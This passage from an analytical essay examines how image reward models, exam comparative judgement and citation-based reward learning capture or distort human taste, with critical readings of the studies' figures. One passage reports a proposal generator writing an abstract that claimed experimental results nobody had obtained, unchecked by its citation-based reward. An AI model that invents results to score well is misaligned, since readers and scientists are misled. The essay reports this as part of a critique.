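| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 | 30,011 |

Only 177 of the museum's images, or 0.07%, scored 6.5 or higher. The figure for LAION's 1.2 billion web images, which had already cleared the lower threshold, is 0.05%, so a museum image was barely more likely to reach 6.5 than one of these web images.

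Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning the predictor judges the world's art by white, Western taste. The table supports this less than it first appears to. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and both departments hold mostly objects rather than pictures. Japanese woodblock prints make up 60 of the 177 top images, and no artist appears more often than Hokusai, with 32. The predictor's preference for flat, figurative pictures, which the team also notes, probably explains more of the differences than geography does. Museums also keep many things for their historical value, so a low score for a Roman lamp needn't be a mistake.

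The WikiArt results are more telling because most of the works are paintings.

| Artist | Median score | Works at 6.5 or above | All works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 | 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 | 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 | 762 |
| Andy Warhol | 5.22 | 0 | 107 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 | 479 |

Cortès and Blanchard were French painters of city views and far less influential than the other three. However, Taylor and colleagues picked these artists from the top and bottom of the range, and the predictor doesn't give canonical art lower scores simply for being canonical. Impressionism, as canonical as any style, had a median score of 5.89, slightly above Realism at 5.87. Cubism had 5.50 and Pop Art 5.05.

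These small differences in score produce large relative differences in the share of works above a high threshold. The median Impressionist work scores only 0.39 points higher than the median Cubist work, but 4.9% of Impressionist works reach 6.5, compared with 0.5% of Cubist works. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reach that score.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that "photorealism" would be a more accurate name for what the predictor measures. That name doesn't quite fit Impressionist paintings or Hokusai's prints. Ma and colleagues found that the same predictor strongly favours oil paintings, and the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese internet company Baidu, describes unduly high scores for AI-generated images. A conventionally attractive, easily recognised scene would fit all three descriptions.

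### Raters who never judged a Picasso

The contest photographs make up 60% of the training images, and how they were scored may explain some of these results. Members of the site voted on how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, and how good it was compared with the other entries. Photographs on grim themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. Photographs that divided voters were often unconventional. The researchers who collected the photographs kept every vote so that this disagreement would be visible, but Schuhmann trained on the averages, which removed it.

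This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Taylor and colleagues did not refit the predictor on other raters' judgments to see whether Picasso's scores would rise, and part of the effect may come from how CLIP represents images.

The raters judged contest photographs, generated images and pictures from the web, so the predictor scores a Cubist portrait by extrapolating from their opinions of other images. The raters may admire Picasso, perhaps because museums taught them to, but the dataset could reflect that only if they were shown his paintings.

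Schuhmann might reply that a low score for Warhol is no error, because the predictor estimates how much people like an image, not its artistic worth. But the predictor is a weak guide even to general appeal. On Ma and colleagues' test pairs, it gave the higher score to the image that annotators preferred only 59.9% of the time, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3. A developer who discards every image below a threshold is also treating the score as a standard of quality, whatever the predictor's maker intended.

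### *The Scream* scores 5.23

HPSv3 predicts general appeal much better, but it also gives many famous paintings low scores. Guo and colleagues' *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a score of 5.23 for Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Polished AI images typically score 10 to 15. The team also scored about 10,000 real paintings, using captions written by a model, and the average was 5.86. Of the eleven image generators that Ma and colleagues ranked, only two versions of Stable Diffusion had lower averages.

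One possible explanation is that these models can't recognize what a painting shows. To check, Guo and colleagues used BLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption matches an image and was not trained on preferences. It gave the paintings 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. The captions were therefore accurate, and even a fairly small model could match them to the paintings. This is only indirect evidence about HPSv3, which is built on a different, larger model.

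The control doesn't address whether scores given with different prompts are comparable. HPSv3 was trained on pairs of images that share a prompt, and training fixes only the gap between their scores. The training data therefore don't determine how Munch's painting, scored with its own caption, should compare with a generated image scored with a different prompt. The 5.23 is suggestive, but a fair test has to score both images against the same text.

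### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues' main experiment meets that condition. They took 300 plain captions of everyday scenes and had a language model rewrite each one to request two to four qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators then made one image from the plain caption and another from the rewritten one. A large vision-language model judged which image fitted the rewritten prompt better, and it agreed well with human judges (a kappa of 0.80). Each scoring model then scored both images against the rewritten prompt and was counted correct if it gave the better match the higher score.

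| Scoring model | Main source of its preference labels | Right |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 96.5% |
| CLIP | None | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Users of an image generator | 85.1% |
| HPS, the first version | Users of an image generator | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76.2% |
| MPS | Annotators | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators | 38.1% |

HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, performed worse than chance. BLIP and CLIP performed best, so even small models could follow the prompts. Training on preferences probably caused the failures.

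The order of the table suggests that it matters whose preferences the reward models learned from. Someone who asked for a gloomy picture will probably choose the gloomy one, whereas an annotator who didn't ask for it may choose the prettier one. HPSv3's guidelines also told annotators not to judge images only by how well they matched the text. The six reward models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause, but the pattern is worth testing.

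Guo and colleagues ran a similar test on emotions. They edited pictures of happy people to change only the emotion, then scored both versions against a prompt describing the negative one. HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. A low score for *The Scream* is consistent with these results.

Photographs of paintings may also differ from HPSv3's training images, since the real images among those were mostly ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,928 photographs from the contest collection Schuhmann had used, all with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure. For each, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject, and HPSv3 scored both against a prompt specifying the effect. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher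 when the photographer had imitated the flaws of old film.

This answers only part of the objection. Ma and colleagues picked their real photographs from the top tenth of each category by aesthetic score, so blurred and grainy photographs were probably rare in training too, or appeared mainly as the rejected image in a comparison. That would explain the low scores, but it wouldn't make them a better guide for developers.

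The bias carries over to generators that developers steer with such scores. In about 64% of cases where the prompt requested an unattractive image, DanceFlux's result fitted the request no better than its ordinary picture. BLIP rated DanceFlux's faces 0.27 for how well they showed anger, against 0.51 for Flux Dev, the standard version. For happiness, DanceFlux scored higher, at 0.61 against 0.50.

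### An entrance test set by artists

HPSv3 is more than a popularity poll because Ma and colleagues screened their annotators. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, with about 80% agreement. To qualify, annotators then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs for which they calculated more than 95% confidence in the winner.

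The entrance test is good at keeping out people who click at random, who would pass about 0.6% of the time, but it is less good at identifying people who judge images as artists do. Someone who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs has a 24% chance of passing, and someone who agrees on 80% has a 63% chance. If the typical artist agreed with the group on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would fail at the first attempt.

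The artists in effect wrote the test used to screen annotators, but other people labeled the pairs. The screened annotators' pairs make up only 652,000 of the 1.52 million used in training. Most of the others came from older public datasets, including 250,000 from the one behind HPSv2. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that this dataset's annotators had no special training in art. Ma and colleagues used a model to select the better examples from it, but the preferences in those examples still came from the same annotators.

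Discarding contested pairs probably matters more than the entrance test. It removes careless votes and keeps the clear cases on which artists and the public agree, such as a malformed hand next to a normal one. It also removes most of the pairs that divide people by taste, and it distorts the few that remain.

Suppose 60% of people prefer images in a polished style to images in an odd one. Nine annotators judge each pair, and a pair is kept only if at least eight of them agree. About 7% of pairs are kept, and the polished image wins 95% of those, even though 40% of people prefer the odd style. A reward model fitted to the kept pairs would learn a score gap of 2.9, when the true gap is 0.4.

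HPSv3 fits both an average and a spread to each image's score, similar to the fix Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for mixed opinions. But after filtering, the training pairs contain little disagreement for the spread to represent.

### Judges from art schools

Baidu gave more weight to training when choosing its judges. In April 2026 it released ERNIE-Image-Aes, a scoring model, and ERIA-1K, a test set of 1,000 images. The people who ranked the test images had backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, and some came from China's Central Academy of Fine Arts. Annotators had to pass a calibration test to take part. Baidu found that aesthetic sensitivity varied widely between people and that training alone did not reliably improve it.

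The images competed in a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs images with similar records. Most comparisons are therefore between images of similar quality, and HPSv3's filter tends to discard such pairs. Each annotator ran a separate tournament because Baidu got inconsistent rankings when several people shared one. The annotators' standards still end up in a single score, but their rankings are combined only after each is complete.

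ERNIE-Image-Aes had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the ranking in ERIA-1K, compared with 0.29 for the LAION predictor, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Baidu built the model and the test by similar methods, so this is good evidence that a model can learn one group's trained taste, but not that the taste is better than anyone else's. Baidu then used the scores to decide how often to use each image in training its image generator.

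ERIA-1K has categories such as photography, illustration and posters, but none for museum paintings. Its annotators judged only which of two images looked more aesthetically pleasing. A trained painter could find a Cortès more pleasing than a Picasso and still consider Picasso the greater artist.

It would be more informative to run a similar tournament with little-known museum paintings and have art-school graduates choose the greater achievement. If a model trained on their choices gave other Cubist works high scores, much of the worth of those works must be visible to trained viewers. Warhol's Brillo boxes would remain a problem because a photograph of them can look the same as a photograph of the ordinary cartons.

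### One team's declared taste

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, decided not to pool tastes. To explain why, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes two users, one who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. A generator could easily learn either taste, but a mixture would satisfy neither person. In July 2025, Krea and Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, released a generator tuned to the Krea team's taste, as The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* reported. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the generator "opinionated".

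According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea's team used its own preference data and found that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger, mixed collections. Public preference datasets had tended to introduce symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions.

Flux Krea was the best of the Flux versions at producing unattractive images on request. BLIP scored those images 0.950 for how well they matched their prompts, compared with 0.893 for Flux Dev and 0.813 for DanceFlux. Krea's choice of taste may not fully explain this result, because the company started from a version of Flux that had not yet had its preference training.

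In Coyne's terms this is extension, since the labels stand in for the designers' judgement. Schuhmann's predictor also depended a good deal on one person's taste, but people who use a generator trained on images it scored above 6.5 may never learn that. Krea's customers know whose taste they are getting and can choose another generator if they dislike it. This openness doesn't give that taste any standing among critics or curators, and Krea doesn't claim that it does.

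For its next generator, Krea put more weight on variety. Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that filtering by aesthetic score builds in hidden biases, because blur can be an artist's choice. They use such scores only to remove extremely poor images and, unlike Baidu, do not show the generator high-scoring images more often. Personal taste still influences the generator later, when the team trains it further on a small set of hand-picked images. But an unfashionable style can stay in the earlier training data at its natural frequency unless its scores are among the very lowest, and users can ask for it.

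## Exam scripts ranked by examiners' paired comparisons

School examiners share an agreed account of what good work in their subject looks like, which most judges of stories and images lack. Comparative judgement relies on this shared account. An examiner reads pairs of students' scripts and decides which script in each pair is better, without using a marking scheme. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry or a closely related one, then turns many examiners' choices into a score for each script. Reward models learn from the same kind of data, and these exams provide the best evidence so far that pairwise choices can capture a community's standard.

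### From loudness to geography essays

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the method in 1927 for measuring perceptions, such as how loud a tone seems. He assumed that an object's perceived quality varies a little each time someone judges it, following a normal curve. A logistic curve gives nearly the same results with simpler mathematics. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, trace its adoption to 1978. Exam researchers call the logistic version the Rasch model, but for paired comparisons its formula is the same as Bradley-Terry's.

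Alastair Pollitt, then at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, began adapting the method to exams in the 1990s and proposed it as an alternative to marking in 2004. He argued that comparisons remove differences in how strictly examiners mark. A lenient examiner might give two essays 14 and 12 out of 15 and a strict one might give them 9 and 7, but both would prefer the first essay. Jones and Wheadon later found that students could assess each other's work acceptably by comparing pieces, but did poorly when they judged each piece separately.

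Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, that was slow because six judges sat round a table and had to wait for each other's paper portfolios. Putting the work online solved this. In the main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The software used earlier results to pair portfolios of similar quality, because a comparison with an obvious winner adds little information. Pollitt published a full account of this adaptive version in 2012. That year he and Whitehouse also reported that 23 teachers and examiners had ranked 564 geography essays with a reliability of 0.97.

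### How many comparisons a script needs

Reliability here means the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between scripts instead of chance. The formula is

reliability = 1 − (typical error of a score / spread of the scores)²

In the Goldsmiths trial, the spread was 4.45 times the typical error, which gives 1 − (1/4.45)² = 0.95.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two scripts, ranking 100 scripts takes 500 to 700 judgements for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) examined 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per script are generally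 enough, but advised researchers to require a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

AI preference datasets often include each response in only one or a few comparisons. A reward model makes up for this by learning from similar responses. The model used in comparative judgement relies only on each script's wins and losses, so it can't score a new script. Exam research can therefore show that examiners' choices reflect a standard, but not that a reward model could learn to recognise that standard in the text.

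### The trouble with pairing like with like

Adaptive pairing can make the results look more reliable than they are. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that reliability can exceed 0.8 even when the choices are random. Suppose all the scripts are equally good, but some win their first few comparisons by luck. The software pairs these winners mainly with each other and rarely with low-placed scripts. Few later results therefore contradict the early luck, and the formula counts the gap between high- and low-placed scripts as real. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that Swiss tournaments, which Baidu used to rank images, can also worsen this bias.

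*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes an experiment with 150 English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at 16. One set of examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive version had a reported reliability of 0.97, but this fell to 0.84 when the researchers corrected it using a subset of essays that had all been compared with one another. Random pairing had a reliability of 0.72, but its scores agreed slightly better with outside measures of the students' ability.

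Kimbell, who worked on the Goldsmiths project, accepts that the original software inflated reliability. Its developers responded by pairing scripts that are further apart, so the higher-rated script has about an 82% chance of winning, up from 66%. They also recommended at least 15 rounds of judging before trusting the reliability figure. Bramley told Kimbell that this would remove the bias, but questioned whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairs are safe and only somewhat slower.

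A better test is to have two panels judge the same scripts and compare their scores. When the software company did this with International Baccalaureate essays, the reported reliability was 0.95, but the correlation between the panels was only 0.64.

### Comparing the scores with other tests

Even if two panels agree, they might both be measuring the wrong thing. *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*, by Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues, tested this for conceptual understanding in mathematics, which experts can recognise more easily than they can define. Students explained a concept in writing, and PhD students in mathematics or psychology compared the explanations. The team then compared the resulting scores with an established test of the same concept and with the students' course results. The software chose pairs largely at random, which avoids Bramley's objection.

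| Concept | Students | Correlation between halves of the panel | Correlation with established test | Correlation with course results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-values in statistics | 20 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Derivatives in calculus | 40 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Letters in algebra | 46 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Bisson and colleagues attribute the 0.09 to the calculus test. Students' answers to its questions were barely consistent with each other, and its results barely correlated with students' earlier mathematics grades (0.09, compared with 0.44 for comparative judgement). Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves only two small studies in which the method's results correlated moderately with those of an established test. In the calculus study, the team gave one of three groups of judges notes on what makes a good answer. The three groups' scores still correlated with each other at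 0.80 to 0.90, so the judges apparently didn't need the notes.

Bisson and colleagues argue that a concept is "defined by how it is perceived, understood and used" by its expert community. This is close to the constitutive reading and, taken alone, would make it unnecessary to check the experts against a test. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, objected to treating the method as valid merely because experts do the judging, partly because studies differ over who counts as an expert. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, largely agreed and replied that this was why they had run so many validation studies, so in practice these researchers treat experts' choices as evidence.

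### Experts, classmates and novices

The choice of judges makes a measurable difference. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock asked first-year mathematics students to describe the limits, continuity and partial derivatives of an unusual function. Three groups then compared the same 168 answers: mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, the students themselves, and social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus. The researchers split the experts and the students into two panels each, and used 1,217 judgements from each panel.

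| Judges | Reliability of each panel | Correlation between panels | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.86 | n/a |
| Fellow students | 0.73 and 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Novices | 0.97 | One panel only | 0.64 |

The novices were the most consistent judges, and their judgements were the furthest from the experts'. In interviews they justified their choices by presentation alone, while experts also discussed the mathematics. A group can agree closely because everyone relies on the same superficial features. Jones and Inglis later described non-experts' judgements as unreliable, which doesn't fit this result. Adaptive pairing may have inflated the novices' consistency score of 0.97, but the software chose the experts' pairs in the same way.

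The comparison is imperfect because the students had only a five-minute demonstration and made about 20 judgements each, while the other judges made 100 or more. One student also admitted to picking the worse answer on purpose. The experts' 0.86 may be a little high, because the researchers seem to have divided the experts into panels only after the software had used all their choices to select pairs. Still, Bisson and colleagues found similar agreement on derivatives without adaptive pairing.

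The correlation of 0.64 between the experts' and novices' rankings probably arises because students who understand the mathematics also tend to write longer, neater answers. The size of the scanned file, a rough measure of length, correlated at 0.45 with both groups' rankings. If a developer hired novices because they are cheaper, a generator trained on their choices could learn to produce long, neat answers without the understanding that usually accompanies them.

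### Which errors cancel

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed why pooling judgements can help. Suppose each examiner picks the better of two scripts 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority on a panel of three is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right about 78% of the time, and larger panels are right more often.

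Now suppose the weaker script is much neater, and neatness sways every examiner, so that each has only a 40% chance of picking the better script. By the same calculation, larger panels are now less likely to pick it than smaller ones.

| Panel size | Majority right, ordinary pair | Majority right, neat but weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

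If a fifth of all pairs were of the second kind, even a very large panel would be right only about 80% of the time. Collecting more labels for a reward model has the same limit.

Random error lowers a correlation, and the standard correction for it raises the students' correlation with the experts in Jones and Alcock's results from 0.77 to roughly 0.88. The remaining gap suggests that the students had a somewhat different standard from the experts, which recruiting more students wouldn't change.

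Examiners' errors cancel out when training has given them the same standard and their remaining differences are personal. One mathematician may favour formal notation and another diagrams, and a mixed panel balances them. Whitehouse and Pollitt note that individual bias is unimportant only if judges share criteria. Their geography judges had no marking scheme but had two official statements of what matters in the subject, one from the exam's aims and one from the national curriculum. The study also found evidence that judges should be teaching at the level they judge. Kimbell cites the education researcher Dylan Wiliam's argument that examiners agree because they have already learned the required standard in a professional community.

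Common training can also create shared errors. If every examiner had learned to overvalue formal notation, comparing panels of examiners would not reveal it. On the constitutive reading, valuing notation that highly might be part of the field's standard, but few examiners would say the same about neat handwriting. Finding such errors requires outside evidence. For example, Jones and Inglis report that secondary pupils' mathematics scores depended on their numeracy but not on how well they wrote, while primary pupils' scores depended on both.

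### Nine experts without a syllabus

Experts outside schools often have no common syllabus. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, who scored machine-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the team fine-tuned a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on each expert's own scores, it matched that expert exactly between 22% and 46% of the time.

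The team also tried a method that edits a small part of the model, starting with a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't fully put their judgement into words, which is also why Bisson and colleagues avoid detailed marking schemes. But the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalising.

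Some experts scored proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of these scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores.

These results are weak evidence against comparative judgement. The experts never compared two proposals, and the researchers didn't pool the experts' opinions. The edited model's accuracy on innovativeness averaged 4%, worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 25 points. It probably used the scale differently from the experts, and comparisons remove much of the effect of such differences. Lin and colleagues instead attribute low accuracy to the need for outside knowledge, but market size, which they also list as requiring it, was among the easiest qualities to predict.

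The study does suggest that the lesson from exams doesn't apply everywhere. Comparisons can remove differences in severity, but they can't make two experts want the same thing from a business idea. Lin and colleagues regard some of these disagreements as legitimate and would have a model represent several experts' views. Pooling those experts' choices into one score would mix their standards, as it did for the two novels. Geography examiners have less of this problem because a syllabus settles many such disagreements before judging starts.

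## Citation counts used as preference labels

Every scientific paper lists the earlier papers it draws on, and databases count how often each paper is cited. These counts are a public record of which research scientists use, though no official list settles which research matters most. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citation counts as preference labels, keeping the pairwise format but without raters. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They argue that ordinary RLHF can't capture a community's preferences because it collects only those of individuals.

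### From citations to pairs

The team began with 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv by the end of 2024. Older papers and papers in busy fields tend to have more citations whatever their merits, so the team only paired papers from the same subcategory and roughly the same date. The paper with more citations counted as the preferred one, provided that it led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. For example, a pair with 100 and 75 citations didn't qualify, because the lead was only 25%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

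The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. During training it answers eight times for each pair. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The judge never scores a paper individually, so training doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula.

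### What the judge can predict

Tong and colleagues showed the judge each test pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it chose the preferred paper both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The best judge was based on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
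|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers from another site | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, as scored by the company Altmetric | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no special training, got 81.6% on the first test. The judge's lead of eleven pairs in a thousand is too small to show that it is better. GPT-5.4 did better than the judge in computer science but worse in physics and mathematics. Still, training on citations made a fairly small open model about as accurate as a strong commercial one.

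The papers from 2025 provide the most important test, because a language model may remember how earlier papers fared, which takes no taste. For example, one of the judge's written explanations favours a paper about Open3D, a software library for 3D data, and mentions that it has over 10,000 citations. Papers from September to December 2025 appeared after the release of the model that the judge started from, so memory can't explain why training raised accuracy on them from 69.6% to 81.4%. However, the team counted citations less than a year after these papers came out, so the test covers early popularity rather than lasting influence.

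Some of what the judge learned applies across fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics, though training on every field raised the physics score to 81.2%. The gain in biology was nine pairs.

The judge's 88.5% on reviewers' scores came from easy pairs. The team took each year's pairs from the top and bottom tenth of submissions, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. As with Underwood's poets, success on such pairs doesn't show that a model can choose between two good papers.

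The result for online attention is harder to interpret. Tong and colleagues take it as a sign that the judge's taste carries over to other measures, but acknowledge that Altmetric scores measure attention and not scientific quality. If a judge trained on citations also predicts which papers will get into the news, it may have learned to recognise merit that both researchers and journalists notice, or it may equally have learned which topics are fashionable.

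### Is a citation count a verdict?

Tong and colleagues call a citation count a "community verdict" and cite Hume on the joint verdict of good critics. Editors reach a verdict when they accept a paper, but a citation count adds up separate decisions by citing authors, who usually haven't considered the other paper in the pair. Authors cite papers to credit a method, to fill in background or to disagree, and all of these citations count equally.

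Citation counts still add up individual choices, but those choices come from trained people who had a practical reason to make them. This is an advantage over hiring general raters, though it is hard to work out what the choices record.

Citation counts often reflect how widely a work is used. Open3D beat a paper with a new method for adding detail to 3D scans because so many researchers use the Open3D library. Another pair compared a new benchmark for testing image classifiers with an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of a popular system for detecting objects. The judge chose the benchmark, partly because that paper also offered a new method. This counted as wrong because the overview had more citations, although plenty of scientists would agree with the judge. Each training pair like this teaches the judge to prefer the more useful reference over the more original work.

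Fame also affects citations. The judge isn't given authors' names, but titles can reveal them. The judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would have more citations than a paper on extracting information from documents, giving Google's "brand power" as a reason. To find out how much such cues matter, the team built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and another 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 points, so the judge has learned more than who is famous and which topics are popular.

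Matching by subcategory does not settle which papers a given paper should be compared with. *Concerns with bibliometrics in resource allocation decisions* (2025) lists this "reference class problem" among the standard objections to citation measures. The memo also warns that these measures can reflect gender and racial bias. One of the team's pairs sets a report on training the chatbot Kimi against a paper on formally verified methods for learning movements. They appeared a day apart in the same subcategory, but far more people work on chatbots. Tong and colleagues praise the judge for choosing Kimi "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". A specialist in formal verification might say the judge ignored rigour.

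The labels also depend on when citations are counted. Tong and colleagues define potential impact as the total number of citations a paper can be expected to receive over unlimited time, but they take their labels from counts on a particular day. Suppose paper A has 40 citations after two years and gets no more, while paper B has 10 and gains 15 a year. A label made after two years favours A, but by five years B has 55 citations and a new label would favour B. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are weak for papers that start slowly.

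Observed citation counts also differ from expected ones, which average over the ways a paper's history might have gone. A database holds only the history that happened, like one of the eight worlds in the music market. With 720,341 pairs, much of the luck in individual papers will average out, but a general tendency to cite famous laboratories won't, because it skews the counts in the same direction throughout the data.

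### Proposals written for the judge

The judge's choices then train a second model to propose research. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight versions, and a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters makes all 28 pairwise comparisons. Each proposal's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, which is a Borda count based on a single model's judgments.

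Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) judged the proposals by majority vote. The larger trained model's proposals won 81.5% of the time against those of the same model before training. Its average win rate against the three evaluators' own proposals rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

The evaluators, like the judge during training, predicted which of two papers would have more citations. The 81.5% therefore shows that the generator learned to do well by this measure, and that its success wasn't limited to one judge. The evaluators' majority vote matched the citation record on 84.4% of real pairs, but real abstracts describe work that somebody did. In one published example, the trained model wrote an abstract claiming that its method recovered more correct answers across several kinds of task, although nobody had run the experiments. The untrained model did the same, so training on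 citations didn't cause the problem, but the reward didn't discourage it either.

The citation data also contributed less than the headline result suggests. When the team used an untrained 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, the resulting generator still beat its starting point 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement came from optimising against a language model's existing predictions of what gets cited.

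### When the count replaces the value

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes two travellers on a long European holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their fitness trackers. Presumably they had bought the trackers to become healthier. Value capture happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified versions of those values, usually numbers, and the simplified versions come to dominate their reasoning. Citation rates are among Nguyen's examples. The simplified versions tend to dominate because they are easier to reason with and to defend to other people. As a result, people stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience and take them "off the rack", as Nguyen puts it.

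The risk of losing earlier, richer values falls on the scientists who use a language model, because the model has none to lose. Tong and colleagues come close to being an example of this loss. They first describe scientific taste as the ability to recognize genuine advances, often before anyone else does, but then formally define it as the ability to predict citations and propose ideas that will receive many. They say that taste may involve more than this, but a scientist who asks the tool for promising ideas will get ideas ranked by predicted citations.

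Scientists already chase citations. The tool might make this worse even if its predictions were perfect, though scientists can refuse a proposal they find dull. Suppose half of the 50 people in a small field would cite an original idea, while 1% of the 5,000 people in a large field would cite a routine one. The routine idea would get 50 citations and the original one 25. In the published examples, the evaluators favour proposals that are easy to adopt and fit current trends, and one praises a proposal as "better-branded".

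If many laboratories took up the judge's highest-ranked proposals, they would work on the same topics and cite one another, so the next set of citation counts would seem to confirm the judge's rankings. Every proposal builds on a given paper, which keeps the generator from abandoning small fields altogether. Developers remove some of that protection when they pick only highly cited starting papers, as this team did.

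### One researcher at a time

Two projects from autumn 2026 reject a single community standard. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) aims to generate research ideas that suit the researcher who requested them. The team collected 400 real requests for research ideas, had language models write five ideas for each, and asked two PhD researchers to rate all 2,000 from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated them. The team then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater.

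| Whose ratings the test used | Model trained on the same person | Model trained on the other PhD researcher | Models trained on language models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Each person's own model did best, which supports using personal models, but the other person's model did nearly as well, especially for the first researcher. The team also tested each model on the same requests it had used to select that model's best version, which gives a person's own model a slight advantage. The difference between people and language models is clearer, although part of it may arise because the models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review. This difference raises a concern about the results of Tong and colleagues, who relied on language models to evaluate their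 proposals.

Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train a small generator. In blind comparisons with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the two researchers preferred their own generator's ideas, one in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17. Coin tosses would produce at least 19 about one time in ten and at least 17 nearly three times in ten, so this is weak evidence.

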